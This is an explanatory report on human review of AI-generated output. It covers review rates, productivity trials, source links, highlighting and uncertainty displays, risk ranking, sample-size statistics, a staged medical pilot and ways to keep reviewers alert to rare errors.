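People also review a smaller share of changes in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap. But among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

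Reviewing AI output can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation METR, ran a trial with 16 developers working on projects they knew well. They randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output, so review accounts for only part of the delay. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

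That trial used tools from early 2025, and the result probably no longer holds. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though either difference could be due to chance. The true saving may be larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

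In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR warns that such answers may be too high, given how far the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed. A company that wants to know whether a review tool saves time should therefore time the reviews rather than rely on reviewers' estimates.

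### Links and passages from the source

Reviewers spend much of their time finding the right place in the source. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe SymGen, a method that shortens this search for text based on a table. The model writes the name of a table cell wherever a figure belongs, and a program fills in the value. A reader who points at the "30" in a basketball report then sees which cell it came from. The program copies the figure, so the model cannot mistype it, but the model can still pick the wrong cell or put a correct figure in a false sentence.

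Sixty people each checked four basketball reports, two with these links and two without. To make faulty reports, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two. With the links, people took 20% less time and were just as likely to find the errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, although they were no more accurate.

Facts in prose are harder to link to their evidence, which may be spread over several paragraphs. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the details wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third received an explanation written by a model.

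Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but those with explanations accepted more of the answers and missed more of the errors. It is therefore safer to show reviewers the source than a model's account of it, although the prompt had told the model to justify each answer, and a neutral explanation might do less harm. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still give the most accurate results for complex answers.

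### Highlights and diagrams

Highlighting is meant to draw a reviewer's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two kinds of highlighting in code suggestions, with 30 programmers. The programmers worked faster when the highlights marked words that a second model predicted they would change, but highlighting words to which the generating model had assigned a low probability brought no benefit. A word can have a low probability simply because several others would have worked as well. Participants also worried about too much highlighting.

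In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of four displays and could open links or search the web before deciding.

| Display of the model's uncertainty | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
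| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. None of the displays had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or speed. One likely reason is that models' confidence scores are often high for wrong answers, so the displays gave little warning of those errors.

Highlights can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *HoT* (2025) marks the facts in a question that a model's reasoning relies on. With these highlights, 63 students took about 15 seconds less to judge each answer to arithmetic and reading questions, but they were more likely to believe the answer was correct.

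Highlighting worked better in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), which marks phrases whose meaning differs between a text and its translation. Bilingual reviewers found more of the critical errors with the highlights, and the improvement was significant for wrongly translated negations. But some reviewers noticed many false alarms and feared they would overlook errors in the unmarked text.

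In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared readers of mammograms who had software to mark suspicious areas with readers who had none. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers who used it were more likely to miss the cancer. This suggests that a reviewer who finds errors mainly in highlighted passages may come to treat the rest of the text as safe. As a precaution, the reviewer can read the text once before seeing the highlights, though this gives up some of the time saved.

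Step-by-step displays are meant to help people follow a long chain of reasoning. ReasonDiag, a tool by Chen and colleagues, draws the steps as a diagram and shows which later steps depend on a faulty one. The researchers first surveyed nine experienced users, who found long reasoning repetitive and had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises. In later interviews, 16 people found the tool more helpful than plain text for locating wrong steps and their causes. Interviews cannot show how many more errors people would find with the tool or how much time they would save.

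In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the step display reduced the estimated chance that a person opened a link from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search from 34% to 25%. People apparently judged the answer from the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. That saves effort, but a diagram drawn from the model's own reasoning cannot show that a premise of that reasoning is false.

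### Starting with the likeliest failures

Reviewers can also save time by checking the most suspicious outputs first. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) split a mathematics problem into subtasks, such as picking out the numbers or subtracting one from another, and have a separate agent carry out each one. A small trained classifier then estimates whether each subtask failed, using an LLM judge's scores on human-written criteria, signs of the agent's uncertainty, and the subtask's position in the plan. VeriLA combines these estimates to rank whole problems by risk, so a reviewer can start with the riskiest problem and go straight to the subtask with the highest estimated risk.

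The classifier was right about 88% of subtasks on average across four sets of problems. Sung and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows how much time the method saves reviewers or whether it helps them find more errors. The accuracy figure may also be too high. On one set of problems, three people labelled 1,975 subtasks, and the researchers kept only the 973 on which all three agreed. The discarded subtasks were probably the hardest to judge.

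*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) measures how well a ranking works by the accuracy of a data set after a person has reviewed and corrected a given share of it. If 80% of the items are correct at the start and the person reviews them in random order, accuracy reaches 90% halfway through. With a perfect ranking, it would reach 100% after a fifth of the items. The paper puts items last if both the source of the answer and an LLM judge consider them correct, so an error that both miss goes to the end of the queue, where a reviewer with limited time may never reach it.

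### What a clean sample shows

A ranked queue also gives a poor estimate of how many errors remain, since the unread outputs differ from the ones at the front. A random sample can provide that estimate. If a share *p* of all outputs are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no error is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of a model's outputs contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none. A company that finds no errors in such a sample can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a random sample of *n* outputs has no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

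A random sample of 300 outputs will probably miss rare, grave errors. If one output in 10,000 would cause a serious loss, the sample has a 97% chance of containing none of them, yet 100,000 outputs would contain about ten. Finding no errors in the sample puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with no errors. These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer detects only 60% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean outputs rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

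A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where errors do more harm. Suppose it has 10,000 invoice records, of which 200 are for very large payments. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about six of the large ones. A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 can be adapted to divide the sample better. Each group gets a share in proportion to

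*N* × *L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of records in the group, *L* the loss from one error, and *p* the expected error rate. If an error costs $5,000 in a large payment and $50 in any other, and both groups have the same error rate, the rule assigns 201 checks to the large payments and 99 to the rest. The company should therefore check all 200 large payments and a random 100 of the others.

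An estimate of the overall error rate must weight each group's results by the group's share of all records. Suppose the clerk finds four errors among the 200 large payments (2%) and one among the 100 others checked (1%). If large payments make up 2% of all records, the estimated overall error rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.0%. Dividing the five errors by the 300 records checked would give 1.7%. Random checks within an algorithm, such as those in SSV, need a similar correction for how likely each output was to be checked.

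Utah is piloting an AI system that prescribes acne treatments, with physician review that decreases in stages. The pilot began in October 2026 and uses software from Nolla Health. According to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

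Approving prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one, whereas later review may find it only after the patient has started treatment. If the first 100 patients' prescriptions contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%, and if the first 500 contained none, it would be about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 would still have a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The pilot reduces the harm from such mistakes by limiting the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

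The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing changes. If the error rate suddenly rose to 5%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would have a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week. The physician could also review every prescription for higher-risk patients, such as those who are pregnant, and keep the random sample for everyone else.

### Staying alert when errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

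Reading text is a different task, but if people also miss a larger share of errors there when errors are rarer, a better model makes human review less reliable as well as less productive. At an error rate of 0.5%, a drop in the clerk's detection rate from 80% to 60% would raise the cost of each caught error from $2,500 to more than $3,300.

In 2026 the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing with false citations, which opposing counsel caught. This incident alone doesn't show why the firm's own checks failed, and inattention is only one possible reason. But opposing counsel had a strong reason to look for faults and could look up each cited case independently. The firm could have asked someone to do the same before filing, perhaps with help from an automated citation checker.

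People with access to the evidence do not always use it well. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, everyone could search the web, but people who saw no uncertainty display still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The evidence also has to be easy to find. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in short summaries of longer texts. Experts examined some of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. Showing them the relevant paragraphs might have prevented many of these false alarms.

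Planting known errors among the real outputs is another way to keep reviewers attentive. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method. Several attempts to stop volunteers from missing rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped them keep finding targets in the long stretches that followed. The practice made volunteers more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other objects, so it should also produce more false alarms. Planted errors are therefore worth adding only if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

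Reviewers' performance on known errors also shows how much they miss. Only 24% of the people in *Real-World Summarization* passed the attention checks, so it is unsafe to assume that a human check is a strong one. Suppose a company plants 60 errors among 1,000 records, and a clerk finds 42 of them along with 14 real ones. The clerk's detection rate is about 70%, though with so few planted errors it could be anywhere from 57% to 80%. At 70%, the records probably contained about 20 real errors, and the clerk missed about six of them.

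This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A changed digit is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a contract, so a reviewer may find most of the planted errors and still miss the real ones. Copies of the model's past mistakes make better planted errors. The company also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anyone uses the records.
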